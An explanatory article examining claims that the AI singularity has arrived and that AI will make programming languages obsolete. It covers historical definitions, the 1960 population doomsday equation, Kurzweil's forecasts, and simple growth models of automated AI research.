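# Claims that the singularity has arrived and that AI will make programming languages obsolete

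## What "singularity" and "programming language" mean in these claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. In 2026, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival SpaceXAI, both said the world may already have reached it, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Musk had also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would write the numeric instructions that processors run, and nobody would need programming languages, the precise notations (such as Python and C) in which people write programs.

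It is hard to judge either forecast without first defining its terms. "Singularity" and "the end of programming" each have several meanings, and a person can consistently accept either claim in one sense and reject it in another.

### The meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave the subject one sentence, did not mention thinking machines, and did not record which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. That fits a breakdown of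 prediction better than a curve shooting upwards, though Ulam did not indicate whether either man meant the term technically.

The British statistician I. J. Good applied the idea to machines. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed that machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The paper treats this as the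 core sense of "singularity". It explicitly assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems and that nothing (a war, a ban, lack of interest) stops each machine from doing what it is able to do.

Good also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and then made his own. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, we will have to discard our models of the future. He had first noticed this problem among his fellow novelists, who used to place the unknowable millions of years ahead and now found it only a few decades away. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people merging with their machines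 through better interfaces, or from biologists improving the human brain. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, we would get a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

Vinge predicts in his abstract that the technical means for superhuman intelligence will exist "within thirty years", which would be by 2023. He is more careful in the body of the essay, where he writes that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

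The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity". *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Central to his account is that people merge their biological thinking with their technology until no distinction remains between human and machine, though he considered the resulting world still human. He arrived at a date of 2045 by extrapolating growth curves.

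These versions do not form a single theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and pointed out that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. But extending today's curves to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's view that nobody can predict that far. It also contradicts Good, since an intelligence explosion would bend the curve sharply upwards. So a speaker who cites smooth exponential progress as proof that the unpredictable has arrived is combining two schools that disagree.

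### A quantity that reaches infinity

The strictest sense of "singularity" comes from mathematics. A quantity has a singularity at a given date if it grows without bound as that date approaches. Exponential growth never does this. For example, money earning a fixed rate of compound interest keeps doubling at regular intervals, but the amount is finite on any date.

A quantity can reach infinity in a finite time only if its percentage growth rate rises with its size. The simplest case is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate is proportional to size. When the quantity doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, and the infinite series adds up to twenty years. Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx, and hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx². In the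 table, both quantities start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10; the hyperbolic column is x = 20/(20 − t).

| Year | Exponential (doubles every 10 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |
| 30 | 8 | no finite value |

In year 5 the hyperbolic quantity is smaller than the exponential one. Someone with ten years of slightly noisy measurements could not tell which column they matched, even though the hyperbolic column has a singularity in year 20 and the exponential column never has one. Feeling that growth is about to become very steep does not help distinguish them either. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and irrelevantly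 flat behind from every point on it.

Yudkowsky applied the halving pattern to AI in a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AIs do that work, their speed doubles after two years. The next two years' worth of work then takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. These intervals add up to four years. Yudkowsky predicted the singularity for 2021 and later marked the article obsolete.

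No physical quantity becomes infinite. The equation stops describing the world at the point where it gives infinity, and something else, such as energy, the speed of light or a shortage of chips, limits growth. Chalmers grants this but replies that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, which leaves room for a great deal of growth.

Growth can also keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes a pair of definitions from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that separate the two cases. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment, while a "Type II" explosion produces infinite output by a finite date. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite and would only look vertical to people without enhancements, so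 his singularity is not Type II.

### "Recursive self-improvement"

Good's loop, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. The phrase has become at least as ambiguous as "singularity". METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found three uses of it. Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help to make better models. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, uses it only if the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

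In an imaginary laboratory, AI writes most of the code, people choose the experiments, and the whole operation runs a third faster than before. Musk, Favaro, Clark and Lambert could agree on every fact about this laboratory and still judge it differently. Musk can say that recursive self-improvement is under way, while Favaro and Clark can say that it has not begun. Lambert would ask to see the growth figures over several generations of models.

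Clark has used the phrase both ways. Cunningham quotes a June 2026 newsletter in which Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, an AI that autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity. Technical papers also use related terms loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that terms like "self-refine" and "self-evolve" lump together very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to one that carries out AI research.

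Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids giving "recursive self-improvement" a technical meaning, to prevent confusion, and starts instead from a quantity that could in principle be measured. This is the percentage by which the rate of further improvement rises when AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, with the number of researchers and the supply of computing power held fixed. If it is less than 1, growth slows down and the process fizzles out. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is greater than 1, growth speeds up without any extra outside input, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

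That number is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is often negative because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second is feedback through AI itself, as better algorithms make more capable models, which help find better algorithms. Full automation of research does not guarantee that the sum exceeds 1, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. The sum could also exceed 1 before full automation, if AI helped human researchers enough.

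(Cunningham and colleagues do give "intelligence explosion" a technical meaning: capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Good's own argument needed nothing so extreme.)

### From a request in English to a binary

Software terms have more settled meanings. Suppose someone asks in English for a program that adds up a shopping bill. A programmer, or a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs, tests and corrects software over many steps), turns the request into source code, which is text in a programming language, with a line such as `total = total + price`. A compiler is a program that translates the source code by fixed rules into instructions for one kind of processor. People can read those instructions in assembly language, a notation that maps almost one to one onto what the processor does. On the processors in most desktop PCs, the addition might become `add eax, esi`, which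 tells the processor to add the number in one storage slot to the number in another. The binary, the file that the processor runs, holds that instruction as two bytes, 01 and F0 in base-16 notation. The Arm chip in a phone needs four different bytes for the same addition, so a developer who wants the program on both machines compiles the same source code twice. Some languages, such as Python, usually work through an interpreter, a program that carries out the source code as it goes, but the interpreter is itself a binary, so the processor still runs only numeric instructions.

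Turning English into source code differs from the other steps because it requires deciding what the program should do. "Add up the bill" leaves open whether to include tax, how to round, and how to handle an item with no price. Whoever writes the source code has to settle these questions. The compiler then determines only how the processor carries out the program. This is why software teams keep and argue over the source code, and treat the binary as something they can rebuild when they need it.

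### Four claims about code

People who say that AI will end programming may mean that programmers will stop typing code. They will describe what they want, and an agent will write the Python or C. Under this claim, the languages remain in use, but people no longer write in them. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, relays Anthropic's statement that Claude authors 80 percent of the company's code, a figure that measures little beyond who types the code.

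A second claim is that programmers will lose their jobs. Whether they do depends on economics as much as on AI. If software becomes ten times cheaper to write and customers want twenty times as much of it, a company may need more people to decide what to build and check that it works, even if none of them writes code. If demand barely grows, programmers may lose their jobs even though software is still written in languages like C and Python.

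Another claim is that people will stop reading code and will judge a program by its tests and behaviour. This has a partial precedent, since most programmers never look at the assembly their compilers produce. They don't need to, because a compiler follows fixed rules that thousands of other users have already tried out. A language model can answer the same English request with two different programs, so someone who stops reading its code is trusting the tests, or a second AI that reviews the first one's work.

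The boldest claim, which Musk made, is that programming languages themselves will disappear. An AI system would turn a request directly into a binary, without producing any source code. This claim does not follow from the others, because agents could write all software without any person reading it and still write it in Rust. In a milder version, AI systems replace today's languages with a new one that suits them better, but if that notation has exact rules and a compiler translates it, it is still a programming language.

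### What to ask of a forecast

Some definitions of the singularity are much easier to check than others. The economist William Nordhaus, in a 2021 paper that Cunningham lists, defined it as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, which anyone can check in the national accounts. A change so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life is much harder to detect as it happens, and Altman's "gentle" singularity, which has no single tipping point, is harder still.

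Only some of the claims give a date. Vinge repeated the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, and he named calendar years to avoid the same criticism. Musk's forecast about binaries also has a deadline, but claims that use "soon" or "in the early stages" do not.

A forecast also needs a mechanism that fits the available evidence. Vinge argued mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware. Chalmers, writing in 2010, thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the missing piece was the right algorithms. People who claim that AI is improving itself usually cite how fast it is getting better. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a mathematical model to show why this is weak evidence. More chips, money or staff can produce rapid progress without a self-amplifying loop,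 and a loop that has just begun to amplify may look like ordinary acceleration for a while. Telling them apart would require measuring, over several generations of models, how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research and how quickly further progress gets harder.

A forecast should also come with an observation that would show it to be wrong. Vinge wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design. Few later forecasters have offered a similar test. For the claims about code, such observations are easy to name. The share of new code that people write themselves bears on the claim about typing code, the number of working programmers bears on the claim about jobs, and the amount of AI-written code that goes into use without human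 review bears on the claim about reading code. To test whether languages are disappearing, one could check whether the work coding agents deliver still contains source code.

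## Singularity dates read off growth curves: the 1960 population equation and Kurzweil's 2045

Two famous dates for the singularity came from fitting a curve to past data and extending it. In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois calculated that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that passed last month without a singularity. In 2005 Kurzweil used the falling price of computing to put the singularity in 2045.

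### Infinite people on Friday the 13th

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual account of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they crowd one another, and then their numbers level off along an S-shaped "logistic" curve. The three thought people were different because people communicate. They form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow faster than a small one. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with N, the number of people, in proportion to N^(1/k), and let the data determine k. This leads to

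N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that came closest to all of them. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. Since 0.99 is almost 1, this is very nearly hyperbolic growth, and population doubles each time half of the remaining years go by. The typical error over two thousand years of data was about 7 percent. The 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, and the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

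The table compares the equation with World Bank figures from *Population, Total for World*, a data series the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes on FRED.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
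| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

World population stayed above the equation's forecast until the mid-1990s, and textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography kept citing the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at about 2.1 percent a year. By 1980 it was 1.8 percent and falling, while the equation required 2.1 percent and rising. Someone who checked only the total population would have thought the forecast was doing well for about another fifteen years.

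It is hard to tell how seriously the three meant it. The subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and they knew the formula failed outside its range because they noted that it put the first human about 200 billion years ago. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* and found that von Foerster, a trained magician, never broke character in public. He wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke too. Still, the article made a practical argument that people should hold their numbers steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

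### Why the curve broke

The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, so people have roughly done what the article asked. They have mostly done so without coercion, with the exceptions of China's one-child policy and India's forced sterilizations. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that found humanity is probably now having too few children to replace itself, for the first time.

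The curve didn't show this because it was fitted to population totals, which don't distinguish births from deaths. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that population had soared mainly because fewer children were dying. That can happen only once, because when nearly all children survive, there are few deaths left to prevent. Parents also tend to have fewer children then. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of von Foerster in the same article.

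Population growth also has a biological limit, as the demographer Dalkhat Ediev pointed out in *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung. The equation required the population to grow by 14 percent in 2020. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so even if nobody died, each of them would have needed to have a baby about every 21 months, and by 2025 two babies a year.

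Ediev does not think the fit was just luck. Larger populations may have produced more knowledge, which helped people survive and multiply. If so, the equation captured a real feedback loop that later stopped working. It is less clear how long the loop had been running. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found that the best fit to the data from 10,000 BCE to 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130. Only the data from 1700 to 2000, the period of industry and fossil fuels, point to 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960.

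Yakovenko, a physicist, plotted one divided by population. On such a chart, hyperbolic growth is a straight line that slopes down to zero, but the points visibly bend away from the line after 2000. He then fitted a new curve that stays finite and peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. The population may already have passed that peak. The World Bank counted 8.22 billion in 2025, after a rise of about 75 million in a year, and Popular Science puts the population at around 8.3 billion now. The United Nations expects the peak in the 2080s.

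Extrapolating from a falling population can mislead in the same way. In a recent article in *Science*, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall extended Japan's current rate of natural decline to the whole world and calculated that the last person would disappear on 5 May 3108. He meant this as a warning against treating a temporary pattern as a law. He applied the same warning to AI, arguing that current progress can be real and important without accelerating endlessly.

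### From people to output

A 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, on population growth and technological change since one million BC, gives a more careful version of von Foerster's feedback loop. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a field or a plough. Twice as many people will have about twice as many ideas, and everyone benefits from each one. For most of history, extra output went into feeding more people instead of making them richer, so more people meant more ideas, which meant more food, which in turn meant more people. If that is right, the growth rate should rise in proportion to population.

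Kremer also used a test that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia with Africa, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas, Australia and Tasmania followed, in order of size.

David Roodman applied the idea to the economy while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) replaces population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to y^B, where y is output. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates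 B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent.

Roodman added random shocks to the model to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He hoped this would make infinity possible but not inevitable. Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE vary enormously, and one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE. But when he started from the actual economy of 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date for reaching it was 2047, give or take 16 years.

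He takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, though he does not expect infinite output. Output might jump, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

Roodman reports that growth has been below the model's predictions at every data point since 1990. Extending the smooth line in his essay gives growth of about 8.5 percent a year by 2026, while the world economy has been growing at about 3 percent.

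The older data also rest partly on guesswork. Roodman quotes the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones on their ancient population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For most of history, the output series is little more than those figures multiplied by a bare subsistence income (the first entry is 4 million people times $400), so it isn't really independent evidence for the pattern that von Foerster found in population.

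Ben Garfinkel's critique, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), centres on the unreliability of the early data. Kremer had claimed that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy, but Garfinkel argued that a few jumps between fairly steady growth rates would explain the record about as well. The economist Robin Hanson had already modelled history that way in 2000, as a series of exponential phases for hunting, farming and industry. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that strict proportionality, B = 1, was beside the point, because any B above zero still leads to a singularity. That is mathematically correct, but it does not help choose between a smooth curve and a series of jumps. Hanson's model also allows for dramatic change, and he suggested that the economy might double in a matter of days in the next phase.

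A separate objection, from demography, explains why growth used to accelerate and why it stopped accelerating. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, set it out in a report for Open Philanthropy on whether growth could pass 30 percent a year by 2100. For ten thousand years, more output led to more people, who had more ideas. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people, and capital and technology alone could not sustain the acceleration. The Slate Star Codex post *1960* (2019) describes the same change and calls 1960 the year the singularity "was cancelled". In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs a growing population, so it is unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. Growth could accelerate again if machines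 did the work of researchers, because a richer world can build more machines even if it has fewer children.

### How Kurzweil got 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil set out his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a 2001 essay. It holds that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress compounds. His main chart shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, from the mechanical tabulators of around 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to microchips. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth would be a straight line, but his points curve upwards. He estimated that the doubling time shrank from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by its end.

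To get from there to human-level AI, he estimated the brain's computing power, settling on about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected hardware that powerful to become cheap in the 2020s, and scientists to supply the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods. Allowing some years for this, he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

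The 2045 date is a multiplication:

- Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second make 10²⁶ for the whole species.
- By the mid-2040s, on his curve, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- The world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
- So each year's new computers are a billion times as powerful as all human brains together.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the threshold he chose, not on any change in the growth curve that year. He projected that the computing power produced each year would match that of all human brains in the early 2030s, but decided that this was not yet a deep enough change to count as the singularity.

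Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's schedule. In his 1999 book, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. That year Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card that performed about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations per second, several hundred times fewer per dollar than he predicted. Even with the less precise arithmetic that suits AI, it was tens of times short. The 2045 date requires much faster progress than this. In his 2005 book, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, so computing per dollar would have to double about every six months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that computing per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years for graphics processors. At that rate, the same billionfold gain would take 75 years.

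Kurzweil nevertheless kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a merger with machines that multiplies human intelligence a millionfold.

### His record

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, which makes him easier to score than most forecasters. In 2010 he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 himself, judging 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, for a rate of 86 percent.

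Outsiders gave Kurzweil's predictions lower marks. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the predictions for 2009 into short statements and had volunteers rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated a little over 40 percent true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, volunteers rated only about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half outright false.

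Much of the gap depends on what counts as a correct prediction. Many of the predictions were more about habits than inventions. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 most text would be dictated, and that by 2019 keyboards and paper books would be rare. Speech recognition and e-books existed by then, so a lenient judge can give credit for the technology, but people went on typing and buying paperbacks. He tended to expect people to change their routines sooner than they did. This is weaker evidence about his forecast for AI itself, which depends on what a machine can do.

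In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who had five minutes took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to play a persona, for the human 73 percent of the time. The test in the bet is much harder, but Kurzweil's prediction no longer seems unreasonable.

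### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the software half of Kurzweil's argument. They wrote that faster chips are no use without programs that can think, and that writing such programs would require a detailed scientific understanding of the mind. They argued that this understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more biologists and neuroscientists learn, the more special cases and new mechanisms they find, and the harder the next step becomes. They called this the complexity brake.

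Kurzweil replied within days. He argued that the brain's basic design can be only so complicated, because the genome, which contains the instructions for building a brain, compresses to about 50 million bytes. Most of the brain's intricacy, he said, comes from repeating simple patterns and from learning. He also pointed out that algorithms are improving, not just chips.

Fifteen years later both sides look partly wrong. Neuroscientists are still a long way from explaining the brain, as Allen and Greaves expected. Kurzweil expected developers to build AI by scanning the brain, but they instead trained large networks on huge amounts of text, without understanding in detail how either the brain or the networks work. His remark about learning has held up better than his plan for getting the software. The brake may still apply to AI research, where easy ideas also run out, but it did not stop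 AI where Allen and Greaves thought it would.

### S-curves

A more general objection is that exponential growth in the real world always ends, usually in an S-shaped curve like that of the fruit flies. Early on, an exponential curve and an S-shaped one are almost impossible to tell apart. In this table, all three quantities start at 1 and at first double about once per period. One keeps growing exponentially, and the other two have ceilings of 1,000 and 100.

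| Periods | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods the largest gap is about 7 percent, the same as the typical error in von Foerster's population data. At that stage the data give almost no evidence of where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. It is therefore unjustified to infer a hundred more doublings from the first three, or to infer that growth is about to end because it must end somewhere.

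Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that when one levels off, engineers move to another, as they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors, and the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. This is a fair description of twentieth-century computing, but it is weaker as a law because it doesn't explain why a replacement must always arrive in time.

Kurzweil also charts milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, plotting how long before the present each occurred against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink towards zero, but people remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so any list of milestones tends to crowd towards the present. Because the chart measures time back from the present, a version drawn in 1900 would have pointed to about 1900, whereas von Foerster estimated his date from the data.

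### Looking for the singularity in the economy

William Nordhaus, the economist whose 20-percent threshold appeared earlier, asked in his 2021 paper whether economic statistics showed any sign of an approaching singularity. Computing gets cheaper very fast, but that speeds up the whole economy only if people can substitute computing for other things. If they can't, growth is held back by the parts of the economy that improve slowly, such as haircuts.

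Nordhaus tested for this substitution, mainly with American data. If consumers are substituting, the share of spending that goes to information goods should grow as their prices fall. If businesses are, capital (machines and software) should take a rising share of income, the amount of capital per unit of output should rise, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of information technology within capital, but so slowly that the threshold would still be many decades away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

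His approach has an advantage over curve-fitting because it looks for the mechanism and could have found evidence of a coming explosion. But the data predate today's AI systems, and the effects of a new technology would probably show up in an economy only after people had used it for years. So the tests are good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to an explosion, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do research.

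### 2029 now looks moderate

For years many experts considered 2029 unrealistic. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle estimate for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. As of December 2026, many researchers consider 2029 a moderate forecast, and some think it is too late.

Kurzweil deserves credit for holding to the date when it was unpopular, but it is less clear that his method deserves credit. The cheap hardware arrived late, the brain scans never supplied the software, and AI companies compensated by spending billions of dollars on computing where he had budgeted $1,000. This gives little support to the 2045 date, which still requires computing per dollar to double every six months for well over a decade.

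## The forecast that automated AI research will run away

Many people who expect a singularity within a few years base their forecast on Good's feedback loop instead of a long-run growth curve. They expect progress to run away once AI systems take over AI research. Economists can define the strength of this feedback exactly, but so far have only rough estimates of it.

### Good's argument step by step

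Written out, Good's argument has five steps:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, so it can repeat step 3.
5. The improvements come fast enough, and are large enough, to amount to an explosion.

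Steps 1 to 4 produce a series of machines, each better than the last, but their abilities could still level off. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, the fourth is 2.5 percent better than the third, and so on. Each machine is better than the one that designed it, but none is more than 22 percent better than the first. Good did not discuss how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Chalmers added the missing premise that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Most of the modern debate is about whether something like this is true.

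Good's wording suggests one machine designing the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a version of this loop that involves a whole organization, with AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres improving AI together.

### The modern version

The best-known modern version comes from the research group Forethought. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Building chip factories takes years, but a company can install better software immediately. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, including model design, training methods and training data.

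Better software adds to the research workforce because more efficient models let the same chips run more copies, and more capable models make each copy a better researcher. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. This would speed up progress immediately, but whether progress would then keep getting faster is a separate question.

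### A simple equation

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency. When S doubles, a company needs half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. S starts at 1 on the day AI takes over the research. Then

dS/dt = g₀ · S^(1+e)

where g₀ is the growth rate on the first day and e is the net effect of two opposing forces, the feedback from better AI researchers and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of g₀ · S^e. If e is zero, the two forces cancel out and growth is exponential. Otherwise the solution is

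S = (1 − e · g₀ · t)^(−1/e)

If e is above zero, S reaches infinity at t = 1/(e · g₀). If e is below zero, S grows forever, but its percentage growth rate falls.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI software becomes about six times as efficient each year, which makes the starting rate, g₀, the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. The paper puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) on a single scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the test. This scale makes it possible to compare models that nobody had run on the same tests.

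| Years after automation | e = 0.2 | e = 0 | e = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 550 | 36 | 15 |
| 2.5 | 82,000 | 88 | 24 |
| 3 | no finite value | 216 | 38 |

With e = 0.2, the equation diverges after about 2.8 years. With e = −0.2, software still improves 38-fold in three years, compared with 216-fold at a constant rate. After one year, the columns are too close to tell apart, because the highest figure is only twice the lowest, while the estimates of yearly progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected for whole AI systems range from 3.5-fold to tenfold.

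Progress can be fast even if e is not above zero. Suppose that automation triples the speed of research on the first day, and that e is −0.2. Growth slows from then on, so Good would not have called this an explosion, though people living through the first year might. Growth drops below its old rate after less than two years. But by the end of the third year, software has improved about 1,350-fold, six times as much as it would have at the old rate.

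Real systems would meet limits before the equation diverged. After two and a half years in the first column, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to what a single modern AI chip could do in about a month. Nobody knows whether software that efficient is possible. The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas companies take months to train each new model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. That would help for a while, but training would always take some time.

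### Estimates of the feedback

Researchers often describe the feedback with r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, then e = 1 − 1/r, so feedback outweighs diminishing returns when r is above 1. The first column of the table corresponds to an r of 1.25 and the last to 0.83.

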